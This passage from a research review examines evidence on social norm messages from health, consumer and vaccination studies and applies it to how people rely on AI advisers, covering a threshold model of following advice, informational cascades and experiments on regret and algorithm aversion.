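Comparison with others is the closest to a descriptive norm, and on its own it had a very small effect. The credible source had a larger effect, but an expert's recommendation conveys expertise and authority as well as approval, so its effect can't be credited to approval alone. The same is true of the Health Department guideline in the chatbot study. Tang and colleagues also looked for trials that simply told workers what others approved of, which would test a purer injunctive norm, but found too few to analyse. Some of the larger effects rest on only two to five comparisons. Adding instructions to comparison and prompts was associated with almost no effect, which is hard to explain.

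The two reviews conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Tang and colleagues' figure of 0.08 comes from a method that gives large trials most of the weight. When they used the method behind Papakonstantinou and colleagues' 0.14, which gives small trials more weight, they got 0.16. They also found signs of missing negative trials but did not estimate the effect corrected for this. The main difference is therefore that only Papakonstantinou and colleagues adjusted their average for publication bias.

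The newer pool also doesn't show that feedback to professionals works better than posters. The 13 studies of healthcare professionals had effects slightly below the average (by 0.03), and the 7 studies of posters and signs had effects above it (by 0.18), but both differences could be due to chance. Similar letters can also have different results. The Chief Medical Officer's letter had an effect of 0.19 in that pool, while a later letter telling practices that they were in the minority whose prescribing had risen by more than 4% had an effect of 0.00.

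### What correlations add

In a much larger body of research, researchers ask people what they think others do or approve of and relate the answers to the respondents' own behaviour. *The Mechanisms of Social Norms' Influence on Consumer Decision Making* (Melnyk, van Herpen and colleagues, 2019) combined 297 such studies of choices like dieting, recycling and using contraceptives, with 110,303 respondents. The table gives the average correlations.

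| | Attitude | Intention | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive norm | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Injunctive norm | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Descriptive norms are more closely related to behaviour than injunctive norms are. They also correlate slightly more strongly with intentions, contrary to the abstract's claim that injunctive norms do. This gap widens in a model that also accounts for attitudes and how much control people feel they have (0.21 against 0.13). Injunctive norms relate more strongly only to attitudes. In this model, the small link between injunctive norms and behaviour runs through intentions, while descriptive norms also have a direct link to behaviour.

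*The Influence of Social Norms on Consumer Behavior* (2022) combined 250 estimates from 22 countries. In *How Social Norms Shape Consumer Actions*, a summary for marketers, Melnyk, Carrillat and Melnyk (2021) recommend describing what people do rather than what they should do. They also advise against mentioning penalties, although the 2019 analysis found that norms had a stronger direct link with behaviour when they came with a stated penalty. They report that citing authority figures does not strengthen a norm. A credible source did seem to help with healthcare workers, perhaps because doctors have more reason than shoppers to heed a senior official.

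A correlation of 0.35 is equivalent to a d of about 0.75, more than five times the unadjusted average in the health trials. Part of the gap probably arises because the correlation also reflects things other than the influence of beliefs about others. Drinking heavily may lead people to assume that everyone drinks as they do. People also choose friends who resemble them, and friends live in similar circumstances. Melnyk and colleagues acknowledge that the effects in their model could run in the opposite direction. Fitting the model cannot show which direction is right, because it would fit the data perfectly either way.

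Messages may also change beliefs only a little. If a message shifts someone's belief about others by a fifth of a standard deviation, their behaviour will change only slightly, even if that belief strongly influences it. Correlational studies can therefore show which beliefs go with which behaviours, and so which are worth trying to change, but not how much behaviour would change as a result.

### Vaccination during the pandemic

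Moehring, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *Providing normative information increases intentions to accept a COVID-19 vaccine*, surveyed 484,239 Facebook users in 23 countries, measuring both beliefs and intentions. The experiment told some people what share of their compatriots said they would take a vaccine before asking about their own intentions, and told others only afterwards. Some saw the share who had answered "yes", while others saw a larger figure that included the undecided, described as people who "may take" it.

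Both versions raised people's estimates of how many others would accept a vaccine. They also raised people's own intentions to accept one, by 0.033 points on a five-point scale for the "yes" figure and 0.039 for the larger figure. With the larger figure, an extra 1.6% of people said they would at least probably accept a vaccine, and an extra 1.9% said they definitely would. Most of the effect was among people who had been unsure.

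Moehring and colleagues did not observe who got vaccinated, but they did follow people up in a smaller American survey. Vaccination was 23.1 percentage points more common among those who had said they would "probably" get vaccinated than among the unsure, and another 17.2 points more common among those who had said "definitely". If intentions created by a message predict behaviour equally well, the message would lead to about seven more vaccinations per thousand people. That could be worthwhile for a sentence that takes almost no effort to add, but the influence on any one person is weak.

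An injunctive version did no better. In *Minimal effects from injunctive norm and contentiousness treatments on COVID-19 vaccine intentions*, Carey, Keirns and colleagues (2022) told people in Great Britain, Canada and New Hampshire that 81%, 70% and 64% of the public, respectively, thought people should get vaccinated. Across the three samples, intentions rose by 0.023 points on a six-point scale, with an interval from −0.032 to 0.078. An effect as small as the one in Moehring and colleagues' experiment falls well within that interval, so the result doesn't show that telling people what others approve of works less well than telling them what others do.

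A message about low uptake can backfire. Carey and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Ryoo and Kim in which telling people that others were not complying made them more hesitant about the vaccine. A reminder that others approved of vaccination removed this effect, much as the smiling face may have kept light users of electricity from using more. In Moehring and colleagues' data, higher reported shares went with larger increases in intentions, but there was little sign of harm in any country. It is unclear how low a figure has to be before it discourages people.

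### When norm messages should work best

Defenders of norm messages can object that a pooled average mixes careful campaigns with careless ones. The approach began in the 1980s, when Wesley Perkins and Alan Berkowitz found that students at an American college overestimated how much their peers drank. Colleges then publicised the true figures so that moderate drinkers would stop thinking of themselves as unusual. On this view, a message should work only if it corrects a mistaken belief about the norm. Sarah Flecke, who co-wrote the 2025 meta-analysis, similarly says in the University of Innsbruck's *Health Campaigns* that designers need to find out beforehand what people believe the norm to be.

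The meta-analysis can barely test this because so few of its studies measured prior beliefs. It also left out trials on student drinking because there are so many that they would have dominated the results. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. A national evaluation by Wechsler and colleagues (2003) found no fall in drinking at American colleges that ran social norms campaigns.

The vaccination experiments did ask about prior beliefs. Moehring and colleagues found clear effects among people who had probably underestimated others' willingness to be vaccinated, but could not show that these were larger than the effects among people who had overestimated it. In an unplanned check that left out people who had guessed 0%, 50% or 100%, they found a difference for one of the two messages. Carey and colleagues found no greater effect among people who had underestimated public approval by at least ten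 percentage points. Correcting a mistaken belief may help, but the two studies best able to show this provide only weak support for it.

Norm messages should also work better when they describe a closer reference group. In both consumer analyses, norms had a stronger relationship with behaviour when they came from family or friends than when they came from people in general. But correlations are most misleading for friends, because people pick friends who already behave as they do. The hotel experiments, which assigned the reference group at random, gave contradictory results. The meta-analysis of health messages did not compare close groups with distant ones. University students, who often read messages about other students, responded more than average by 0.17, but this difference shrank to 0.01 after the adjustment for publication bias.

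The evidence for repetition comes from a few long campaigns. Perkins led a statewide media campaign about alcohol that lasted 15 months, and its effect of 0.99 is among the largest in the health pool. Melnyk and colleagues (2019) contrast a three-year campaign against student drinking that succeeded with a similar six-week campaign that failed. Among healthcare workers, however, interventions delivered once had an average effect of 0.25, compared with 0.06 for those delivered more often. Tang and colleagues suggest that repeated feedback may look less effective than it is because researchers use it for the most stubborn habits, but their data still give no reason to expect repetition to strengthen a weak message.

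### What to expect in a new setting

A reasonable first guess for a descriptive message in an untested setting is an average effect between 0 and 0.15, with a fair chance that the effect in that setting lies outside this range. The guess for an injunctive message has to be vaguer because few trials have isolated its effect.

An experiment needs about 1,570 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.1. With 100 people in each group, the effect would have to be about 0.4 for the same chance of detection, and most effects in the trials were smaller than that. So if a small experiment finds a strong effect of norms on a new behaviour, the estimate is probably too high.

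## What the norms literature predicts about reliance on an adviser

A norm message about an adviser can make people follow more advice without improving their decisions. Whether their decisions improve depends on how accurate the adviser is, how well the user can check the advice, and what the user takes the norm to mean. A small model illustrates how these factors combine, using invented numbers. It has not been fitted to data.

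### A threshold for following advice

Suppose that a user follows a recommendation when

L + e + n + s > 0.

- L is how likely the user thinks the adviser is to be right.
- e is the result of the user's own check, positive if it supports the advice and negative if it contradicts it.
- n is the evidence that the user reads into the norm.
- s is the social cost of refusing the advice, which is negative if others frown on relying on it.

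The first three terms are log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A chance of 50% gives 0, 80% gives 1.39 and 20% gives −1.39. On this scale, independent pieces of evidence add up. The scale can also express the social cost as the amount of evidence needed to outweigh it, although the cost is not itself evidence. Informational influence therefore enters through n and normative influence through s.

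*Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* (Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar sum to estimate how people weigh their own information against human and AI advice. Each clue in the experiment was right two-thirds of the time, so it counts for 0.69 in the sum.

Suppose a health worker has to choose between two options, such as vaccinating now or waiting. The AI is right 80% of the time, so L is 1.39. Her own check is right 85% of the time, so e is 1.73 when it agrees with the AI and −1.73 when it disagrees. Her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. When her check agrees with the AI, the sum is 3.12 and she follows the advice. When it disagrees, the sum is about −0.35 and she rejects the advice. She therefore always goes with her own check, so she rejects 15% of the right advice, follows 15% of the wrong advice and decides correctly 85%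 of the time.

Now every recommendation comes with a note that most of her colleagues follow the AI's advice. If she treats the note as another independent clue worth 0.69, the sum is above zero even when her check goes against the recommendation, so she follows every one. The table shows this result and some variations.

| Situation | Over-trust | Under-trust | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
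| AI right 80% of the time, no message | 15% | 15% | 85% |
| The same AI, with the message | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| AI right 90% of the time but believed to be right 80%, no message | 15% | 15% | 85% |
| The same underrated AI, with the message | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| AI right 80% of the time, check right 95%, no message | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| The same AI and better check, with the message | 5% | 5% | 95% |

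The message harms her decisions with the first AI because it appears equally often with right and wrong advice, so it doesn't help her tell which recommendations are right. If it appeared only when a colleague had independently examined the recommendation and agreed with it, and such colleagues were right two-thirds of the time, 89% of the recommendations with the message would be right, and she would do well to follow them.

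With the underrated AI, the same uninformative message improves her decisions, because she misreads it in a way that makes up for her mistaken view of the AI. Calibrated trust falls from 0.7 to 0 with both AIs, so it does not reflect this improvement.

People do underrate advisers in this way. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes students who flew a simulated aircraft with a computer aid. The aid's instructions were right 94% of the time, but the students estimated about 82%. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analyses data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with the help of GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, both released in 2024. Having an AI raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, yet people gave its information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Kong and colleagues estimate that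 correct weighting would have added another 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama. Encouraging people to follow the AI more could therefore have raised accuracy with the stronger model.

Approval moves the threshold just as evidence does. If the health worker's supervisor likes staff to follow the AI, a social penalty of only 0.4 is enough to make her follow all its advice, with the same errors as before. Disapproval has the opposite effect. A worker who believes the AI is right 90% of the time will follow it even against her own check, but a social penalty of −0.5 makes her go back to her check. Her accuracy then falls from 90% to 85% if she was right about the AI, but rises from 80% to 85% if the AI is right only 80% of the time.

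The jump from 15% to 100% comes from the simplifying assumption that her check has only two possible strengths. Real checks range from a vague doubt to near certainty. If the strength of the check follows a bell curve and the check alone would be right 85% of the time, the message raises over-trust from 36% to 49% and lowers under-trust from 4% to 2%. The share of correct decisions falls only from 89.3% to 88.6%. A norm message could therefore change how much wrong advice people follow while barely affecting their overall accuracy.

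*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found in an experiment that showing people second opinions from human peers lowered their over-reliance on an AI model and raised their under-reliance, with no significant effect on appropriate reliance. People became more reluctant to follow the AI whether or not it was right, which fits the idea of a moving threshold.

The model leaves out at least two complications. First, a user's check may draw on the same evidence as the AI. A health worker who learned the vaccination schedule from an outdated guideline should gain little reassurance when a chatbot trained on that guideline agrees with her, but she may treat its answer as independent evidence. Kong and colleagues show that when the overlap is large and users ignore it, a more capable AI can make their decisions worse.

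People may not weigh every piece of advice. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments with over 1,100 people in which between 34% and 55% of responses changed after advice, depending on the task. The source of the advice, AI or human, affected how often people changed their answers but had little effect on the size of the changes. The paper therefore proposes that people first decide whether to use advice and then decide how much to adjust. A norm about using AI might act mainly on the first decision, and a single threshold cannot show this.

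### Norms of following and norms of checking

If the health worker hears that most of her colleagues accept the chatbot's answers, she learns a norm of following, which moves the threshold. If she hears that most of them look the answers up in the official schedule, she learns a norm of checking, which can improve e. In the table, a check that is right 95% of the time cuts both error rates to 5%. The misleading message is then too weak to override a check that disagrees.

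The norm only helps if it makes people check advice better. The nearest evidence concerns accountability, which means expecting to have to justify one's views to someone. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment and university tuition. Some expected to defend their opinions to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they did not know.

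Participants who knew the views of the person they had to justify their opinions to moved towards those views, provided they had written down their thoughts before giving an opinion. Those who did not know the person's views thought in more complex ways, scoring 2.05 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.56 among people who did not have to justify anything. The pattern reversed among participants who gave their opinion first and wrote down their thoughts afterwards. Those who did not know the person's views scored 1.39, and those who did not have to justify anything scored 1.64. Participants who had to justify an opinion they had already given seem to have spent their effort on defending it.

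Users may therefore simply agree when they know their supervisor favours the AI's answer, but think more when the supervisor asks for reasons without revealing a preference. The supervisor also has to ask before the user accepts an answer. The experiment shows that people thought in more complex ways, but it does not show that they judged better, because the political questions had no correct answers.

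Results on actual performance are mixed. *Quality of decision making and group norms* (2001) reports two studies in which a norm of critical thought improved groups' decisions and a norm of consensus did not. The second study found no effect on individuals' decisions, so such a norm may not help someone using a chatbot alone. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some airline pilots accountable in a flight simulator and found that this did not significantly change their performance. Tetlock told Government Executive in 2017 that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

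People could check advice more than they do. In Skitka's study, an aid gave students six wrong instructions that contradicted their other instruments. The students knew that those instruments were always accurate, yet they followed 3.92 of the six instructions on average, and only one student followed none. In the model, a check that is never wrong would outweigh any evidence in favour of the aid. Many students probably did not look at the instruments, or looked and trusted the aid anyway.

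A norm of checking AI answers might spread through a group or collapse. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 users who could solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. With a poor AI and hard tasks, users verified 29% of the time when colleagues' habits did not affect them. When unchecked use became more attractive the more colleagues did it, verification fell almost to zero and the measure of over-reliance rose from 0.30 to 0.52. Letting users learn from colleagues' experience with the AI did not have this effect.

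Biswas also tried several remedies in a simulated group where unchecked use was already common and only 4% of decisions involved verification. Making verification visible brought everyone back to verifying, while making it easier raised the rate only to 12%. The comparison is biased toward visibility because Biswas made the influence of visible verification more than three times as strong as that of visible unchecked use. The simulation shows what would happen if people copied one another's checking habits, but an experiment would be needed to establish whether they do.

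A norm of checking can also go wrong. A health worker who hears that her colleagues verify every answer may conclude that the chatbot is unreliable, or that her colleagues look down on people who trust it. She would then follow less of its advice, both correct and incorrect, without checking any better. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), however, suggests that checking a chatbot may be a routine habit that does not depend on how much the user trusts it. If so, a norm could encourage the habit without lowering trust.

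### When agreement adds no evidence

In the model, the user decides how much evidence a norm contains, and economic theory gives reasons to think the right amount is often close to zero. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes people who choose one after another, each seeing what the earlier ones did but not why. An informational cascade begins when someone's choice no longer depends on their own information.

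Suppose health workers decide in turn whether to adopt a new practice, and each has a private impression of it that is right two-thirds of the time. The first worker follows her impression. The second can infer her impression from her choice, so he copies her if his own agrees and tosses a coin if it does not. If both adopt the practice, the third worker should adopt it even if her own impression is unfavourable, because the first worker's impression was favourable and the second's probably was too. Later workers therefore can't infer the third worker's impression from her choice, so the fourth worker and everyone after are in the same position as the third.

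A hundred workers can therefore agree because of two people's impressions. With these numbers, the formula in the 1992 paper gives a 29% chance that the group settles on the wrong option, only slightly below the 33% chance that a single worker would be wrong. This can happen even though no worker is irrational or afraid of disapproval. In a later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out that the group would eventually settle on the right option if people could see one another's private information as well as their choices. They also stress that cascades are fragile because they rest on little evidence, which a small amount of new public information can outweigh.

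When everyone consults the same AI, a cascade can start with the first person. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) add such an AI to the model in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, as a label that predicts whether a news story is true. If users believe the AI is at least as accurate as their own impression, the first user copies it and so does everyone else. Suppose the AI is right 85% of the time and each user's impression is right 70% of the time. An outsider who mistakes ten matching judgements for independent opinions would put the odds that they are right at about 4,800 to 1. The true odds are less than 6 to 1, because the only evidence is the AI's single prediction.

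If the health worker's colleagues copied the chatbot's answer, their agreement gives her no reason to raise n above zero, because L already accounts for the chatbot's accuracy. Their agreement is informative only to the extent that they checked the answer themselves. It can still affect s, because rejecting the answer will set her apart from them however they reached their view.

Real users vary more than those in the theory. Lu and colleagues reanalysed 480 sequences in which 11 people took turns judging a news story, some with an AI's help. On average, people who saw the AI's prediction after forming their own impression gave it about half the weight of that impression, and as much weight as three or four earlier users' judgements. Complete agreement with the AI was rare. About 20% of people gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression, which is enough to start a cascade.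 The AI was right 75% of the time and people's own impressions about 52%, so most participants would have done better to follow it more.

Lu and colleagues also simulated users who misjudge the AI. When users whose own impressions were right 70% of the time trusted an AI that was right only 55% of the time too much, the share of groups that reached the correct answer fell from about 77% to 55%. Users who trusted an accurate AI too little only lost the benefit of its information. This suggests that encouraging people to follow an AI before anyone has measured its accuracy is riskier than encouraging them too late.

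### Predictions

The model and the experiments on norms lead to the following predictions about AI advice:

1. A norm of following will make people follow more right advice and more wrong advice. Whether their decisions improve will depend on how accurate the AI is compared with what they believe. An experiment in which such a message increased only the following of right advice would count against this.

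2. Norms will change more decisions when people are unsure. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, when the evidence was evenly balanced, participants kept to the diagnosis that their own clue suggested 69% of the time if a human adviser backed it and 57% if an AI did. When the evidence was strong, both figures were 89%, although they may have been too close to the maximum to differ. Asch's students sometimes denied what they could plainly see, so pressure can also matter when the answer is obvious, but it should do so less often. An equally large effect on confident and unconfident users would refute the prediction.

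3. A message that few people use or follow AI will reduce reliance on right and wrong advice alike, even if its author means to encourage use. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) found that choosing an AI increased people's regret, but less so when using AI was the norm. A message that use is rare but growing may escape this effect. The prediction fails if low figures leave reliance unchanged.

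4. Approval and disapproval will matter more when other people can see the decision, while evidence that people read into a norm will still influence them in private. If a message about approval works equally well when nobody can find out, people are probably treating it as information or have adopted the norm as their own.

5. When most colleagues use an AI but a supervisor disapproves, people will move towards whichever norm they have just been reminded of. This comes from focus theory. The threshold model simply adds the two influences together, so it predicts that a reminder with no new content will make no difference. An experiment that varies only the reminder could decide between them.

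6. A norm of checking will reduce both over-trust and under-trust, provided that people have the means to check and do so before they accept the advice. If they instead follow less advice of both kinds, the norm has worked as a warning or as disapproval.

7. Agreement among people who used the same AI will persuade others more than it should. Telling users about the shared source should weaken the effect if they were treating the agreement as evidence. If the effect stays the same, either they do not take the overlap into account or they are responding to social pressure, and comparing public with private decisions would help to show which.

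## When consulting an AI is, or is not, what most people do

A health worker usually has some idea whether her colleagues consult a chatbot. In most experiments on how such beliefs affect people's willingness to use AI, researchers explain the effect by regret, saying that people expect to feel worse about a bad outcome if they reached it by an unusual choice. People in these experiments are more willing to choose an AI when AI use is the norm, but it is much less clear that they make better choices.

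### How common AI use is

Almost 18% of the world's working population used AI in the first quarter of 2026, so most did not. But people compare themselves with those around them, and some groups use AI far more. *The Double-Edged Sword of AI Efficiency* (Zhu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) cites a report that a third of organisations routinely use generative AI in at least one business function. At the elite college surveyed in *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), between 53% and 81% of students had adopted it, depending on the group.

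Students at the college believed, on average, that 65.2% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork. Groups with more users gave higher estimates, which suggests that students judge from the people they know. The paper concludes that students overestimate how many of their peers use AI, especially in groups that use it less, such as women, white students and those studying humanities or literature. An inflated norm could speed up adoption, and whether that is good depends on whether AI helps students learn or keeps them from developing skills.

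Students may have overestimated one another's use of AI by less than the survey suggests, because some may have been reluctant to admit their own.

How common it is to consult an AI also depends on the task. A student who hears that most of her classmates use AI for schoolwork does not learn whether most people ask an AI to interpret a blood test. Overall figures for AI use are therefore a poor guide to the norm people have in mind when they decide whether to take a particular kind of advice.

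### Regret after an unusual choice

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed norm theory in 1986. In a typical example, two drivers each pick up a hitchhiker and are robbed. One driver picks up hitchhikers all the time, and the other normally never does. Most people expect the second driver to feel more regret. According to the theory, someone who made an unusual choice can easily imagine having done the usual thing instead, and a bad outcome feels worse when a better one is easy to imagine.

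People who foresee this regret can avoid it by doing what is usual, even if something else would work better. Bogard (2022), in *Three Essays on Norms*, cites a study of elite goalkeepers, who nearly always dive to one side when facing a penalty. Diving so often is not the best strategy, but a goalkeeper who doesn't dive and concedes a goal has more to regret.

Unlike fear of disapproval, anticipated regret can affect a choice that nobody else knows about. In the threshold model of the previous section, it would act like the social cost *s*. It should matter most when people expect to learn the outcome, and research on regret supports this. A health worker who never learns what became of a patient has less reason to fear regretting her advice.

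### When a blood test goes wrong

Bogard ran five experiments with Suzanne Shu to test whether norm theory explains algorithm aversion. Earlier research mostly studied tasks that people usually do themselves, such as selecting students, so Bogard and Shu suspected that participants who avoided the algorithm may have been avoiding an unusual procedure rather than the algorithm itself.

In their first experiment, 1,168 Americans read about Smith, who has a blood sample analysed for a rare condition. In one version a doctor nearly always does this analysis, and in another a computer algorithm does. Smith chooses either the usual procedure or the alternative. The result is wrong, and Smith turns out to have the condition. Participants then rated, from 0 to 6, how much Smith would regret the choice.

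Choosing the unusual procedure added 1.14 points of expected regret, and choosing the algorithm added 0.58. When doctors were the norm, choosing the algorithm added both amounts, so participants expected 1.72 points more regret than if Smith had chosen the doctor. When algorithms were the norm, choosing the doctor broke the norm. Participants then expected 0.55 points less regret from choosing the algorithm than from choosing the doctor, so the aversion reversed. When the two effects add up in this way, the aversion reverses whenever breaking the norm adds more regret than using an algorithm.

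The wording weakens the result because participants read that the usual procedure was 99% accurate but saw no figure for the alternative. They may have thought Smith foolish for giving up a procedure with known accuracy rather than for departing from custom.

The second experiment, with 548 people, used nearly the same story and also asked which procedure participants would choose for their own blood test. The table shows how many would switch away from the procedure that had failed Smith, excluding people who had no preference.

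| | Would switch after the doctor's error | Would switch after the algorithm's error |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors usually do the analysis | 28% | 96% |
| Algorithms usually do the analysis | 76% | 56% |

The norm made a large difference to these hypothetical choices, but in Bogard and Shu's statistical analysis, expected regret explained only about a sixth of its effect on switching. Even that estimate is correlational, because they measured regret without varying it separately. Many participants may have assumed the usual procedure was more accurate, especially as the story gave them a reason to think so.

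The regret ratings also supported the theory less this time. Using an algorithm added 0.80 points to expected regret, and breaking the norm added 0.73. When algorithms were the norm, participants expected about the same regret whether Smith had chosen the algorithm or the doctor, so the norm removed the aversion but did not reverse it.

### Gambling, navigation and real money

A third experiment moved the story to a football betting pool, where Smith pays $10 for a chance to win $1,000 and loses. The 469 participants expected 0.76 points more regret when Smith had broken the norm. When Smith had followed the norm, they did not expect reliably more regret from using an algorithm than from using a human forecast. Smith was the human forecaster in this story, so there was no expert to blame for the loss.

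Bogard and Shu then tried a task in which people already have a view of what is usual. They asked 390 participants to read about two travellers who each miss a flight after changing route, one on a cab driver's advice and the other on Google Maps' advice. When asked what they would do in a similar situation, 72.2% preferred Google Maps, compared with 71.4% of a separate group that had read about no failures. The failures do not seem to have put people off the algorithm, contrary to what Dietvorst and colleagues' work would suggest, although the human's advice failed too.

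Participants who thought navigating with Google Maps was more normal were also more willing to use it. This is only a correlation, but it has the advantage that nobody told participants what the norm was.

The fifth experiment is the most informative because participants' bonuses depended on their choice. Its 911 participants played recruiters for a baseball team. They saw predictions for ten players and how each player eventually performed. The predictions were identical, but half the participants were told they came from a talent scout and half that they came from an algorithm. Participants next read a passage presenting either scouts or algorithms as the usual way to make such decisions in professional baseball. They then chose whether a scout's or an algorithm's forecasts would determine their bonus, which was 10 cents for every forecast close to a player's actual performance.

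People turned away from whichever forecaster, the algorithm or the scout, was not the norm. Their odds of switching to the other forecaster were 6.6 times as high when the one they had seen was unusual as when it was usual. With the norm held constant, they slightly preferred the algorithm.

This shows that a norm can change a paid choice by a lot, but not that regret was the reason. Professional teams lose games and money if they judge players badly, so their habits are good evidence of what works, and a participant who cared only about the bonus could sensibly have followed them. The participants also made a single choice between two sources rather than deciding whether to accept each forecast.

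### When a client complains

Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes adapted the blood test experiment to office work in *Would I regret being different?*. Their 245 British participants imagined being new at a consulting firm, with a market report to write and no clear idea how to begin. They could ask a senior analyst or an AI tool such as ChatGPT. In the scenario, they noticed that either their manager or their colleagues usually asked one of the two. They then read which one they had chosen and that the client had complained that the report lacked critical insights. Participants rated their regret on five questions, which were averaged into a score from 1 to 5.

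Using the AI added 0.89 points and breaking the norm added 0.25. Because the penalty for using the AI was larger, the aversion did not reverse when asking the AI was the norm, but it shrank to 0.62 points, from 1.14 when asking the analyst was the norm. The paper treats this shrinkage and the penalty for breaking the norm as separate findings, but in a design with two norms and two choices they are the same result.

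The table compares average regret with the second blood test experiment, which used a scale from 0 to 6.

| | Chose the human | Chose the AI or algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Blood test, doctors usual | 3.33 | 4.85 |
| Blood test, algorithms usual | 3.87 | 3.95 |
| Market report, analyst usual | 3.19 | 4.32 |
| Market report, AI usual | 3.25 | 3.91 |

For the market report, people who used the AI regretted it 0.41 points less when using it was the norm. Those who asked the analyst regretted their choice almost equally whatever the norm was. The difference between these two effects is just within what chance could produce. If the difference is real, a norm of using AI reduces regret about using it without increasing regret about asking a person.

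A rough calculation helps to show what these ratings would mean for a decision. Suppose that one of the two advisers is right and the other wrong, and that people choose so as to keep their expected regret low. If *p* is the chance that the AI is right, they should choose it when

*p* > regret after a wrong AI ÷ (regret after a wrong AI + regret after a wrong human).

The ratings for the blood test put this bar at 59% when doctors are the norm and 51% when algorithms are. For the market report, after shifting the scale to start at zero, the bar is 60% when the analyst is the norm and 56% when the AI is. So when the human is the norm, people would require about the same advantage from the AI in both cases. Making the AI the norm would remove most of that requirement for the blood test but less than half of it for the report. The calculation treats the ratings as exact measures of how much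 people dislike regret, which they surely are not. It also suggests that regret alone could affect only fairly close decisions, since someone who thought the AI had an 80% chance of being the one that was right would choose it under any of these norms.

### Why the results differ

Kornowicz and colleagues suggest that regret is stronger when more is at stake, as with a medical test. That can't be the whole explanation, because breaking the norm also mattered for a $10 bet on football. They also note that their five questions may measure regret differently from Bogard and Shu's single question.

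The strength of the norm is a more likely reason. Smith's blood test was "nearly always" done in the usual way, with 99% accuracy. The new consultant noticed what a manager or some colleagues usually did, but learned nothing about how well it worked. If much of a norm's effect comes from what people infer about accuracy, the blood test should produce a larger effect, as it did.

The human alternative also differed. A senior analyst can tailor guidance to the firm and take some of the blame if the client is unhappy. Participants' written comments fit this explanation. When they imagined asking the analyst although AI was the norm, a recurring comment was that the expert was to blame. When they imagined using the AI, they more often said that it was quick or that they had not wanted to bother anyone, which is a weak defence once a client has complained. In the football story, the human forecaster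 was Smith, who had nobody else to blame, and the extra regret from using an algorithm mostly disappeared. Kornowicz and colleagues did not vary who could take the blame, so this explanation is a guess that a new experiment could test.

The task may also matter, because a blood test has a right answer while a market report needs judgement. People may readily believe that ChatGPT produced a report without insight. The experiments also differ in country and date, and the older ones concern specialised algorithms rather than chatbots. No single experiment has varied these features, so we cannot tell which of them is responsible.

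Whether the norm came from a manager or from colleagues made no significant difference. Regret was 0.16 points higher when it came from the manager, but that figure includes people who had followed the manager's example. A better comparison is the regret added by breaking the norm, which was 0.22 points for the manager's norm and 0.24 for the colleagues' norm, based on group averages. With only 22 to 36 people in each of the eight groups, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The story also avoided any hint that the manager approved of one option, and such hints matter more in real offices.

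### Showing people how many others used the algorithm

Before chatbots were widespread, Alexander, Blinder and Zak (2018), in *Why trust an algorithm?*, had participants solve timed mazes for money. Participants could pay for help from an algorithm that they knew to be imperfect. Information about how many others had adopted it affected their decision more than information about its accuracy.

This is hard to justify as a use of evidence, because other people's choices are useful mainly as a clue to how good the algorithm is, and someone who knows its accuracy has less need of the clue. Perhaps people find a percentage of past users easier to interpret than a percentage of correct answers. The result also depends on which figures the researchers show, since a very high adoption rate would probably outweigh a middling accuracy rate, and a very high accuracy rate might outweigh a middling adoption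 rate.

Alexander and colleagues also recorded physiological signs of mental effort. People who adopted the algorithm after learning about others' use were more engaged and did better at the mazes than those who adopted it without any information. A norm of use might therefore make people work with an algorithm more attentively. But participants chose whether to pay for help, so the two groups may have differed to begin with.

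*Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information* (2024) describes a simpler test with 254 people, run two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Participants had to forecast a share's price ten times and could base their bonus on their own forecasts or on an algorithm's. All of them learned that in the past the algorithm had come within 10% of the actual price six times out of ten. Some also learned that few earlier participants had used the algorithm, and 52.0% of this group chose it. Others learned that most had used it, and 65.4% of them chose it.

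The difference of 13 percentage points is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.3, which is large for a norm message. Small experiments tend to exaggerate effects. This one also compared a discouraging message with an encouraging one, and comparing either with no message would probably show a smaller effect. Without a no-message group, it is also unclear whether the high figure attracted people or the low figure put them off. The paper reports that the effect occurred mainly among women, but it was not statistically significant among women or men separately.

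The two adoption figures came from a pilot study of 29 people, whom the researchers had split in half by how much they liked engaging with technology. In the half that liked it more, 36% had used the algorithm, compared with 71% in the other half. Both figures were true, so someone could have honestly cited the higher one to encourage use or the lower one to discourage it. The example also shows that people who like technology more are not necessarily more willing to defer to it.

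Even with the encouraging message, a third of participants relied on their own forecasts, which cost them money. The algorithm missed the actual price by 8.6% on average, while people who relied on themselves missed it by 18.5%. The message was good advice in this experiment because the algorithm was the better forecaster. If the algorithm had been worse, the same message would presumably still have led people to use it, and they would have earned less.

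### Regret is not reliance

Regret ratings measure how people expect to feel after a bad outcome, not whether they follow advice. Someone can fear regretting a decision and still follow the AI, or be comfortable with AI but reject its answer because it looks wrong. The regret experiments also told participants what they or Smith had chosen, so the ratings do not show what participants would have chosen themselves.

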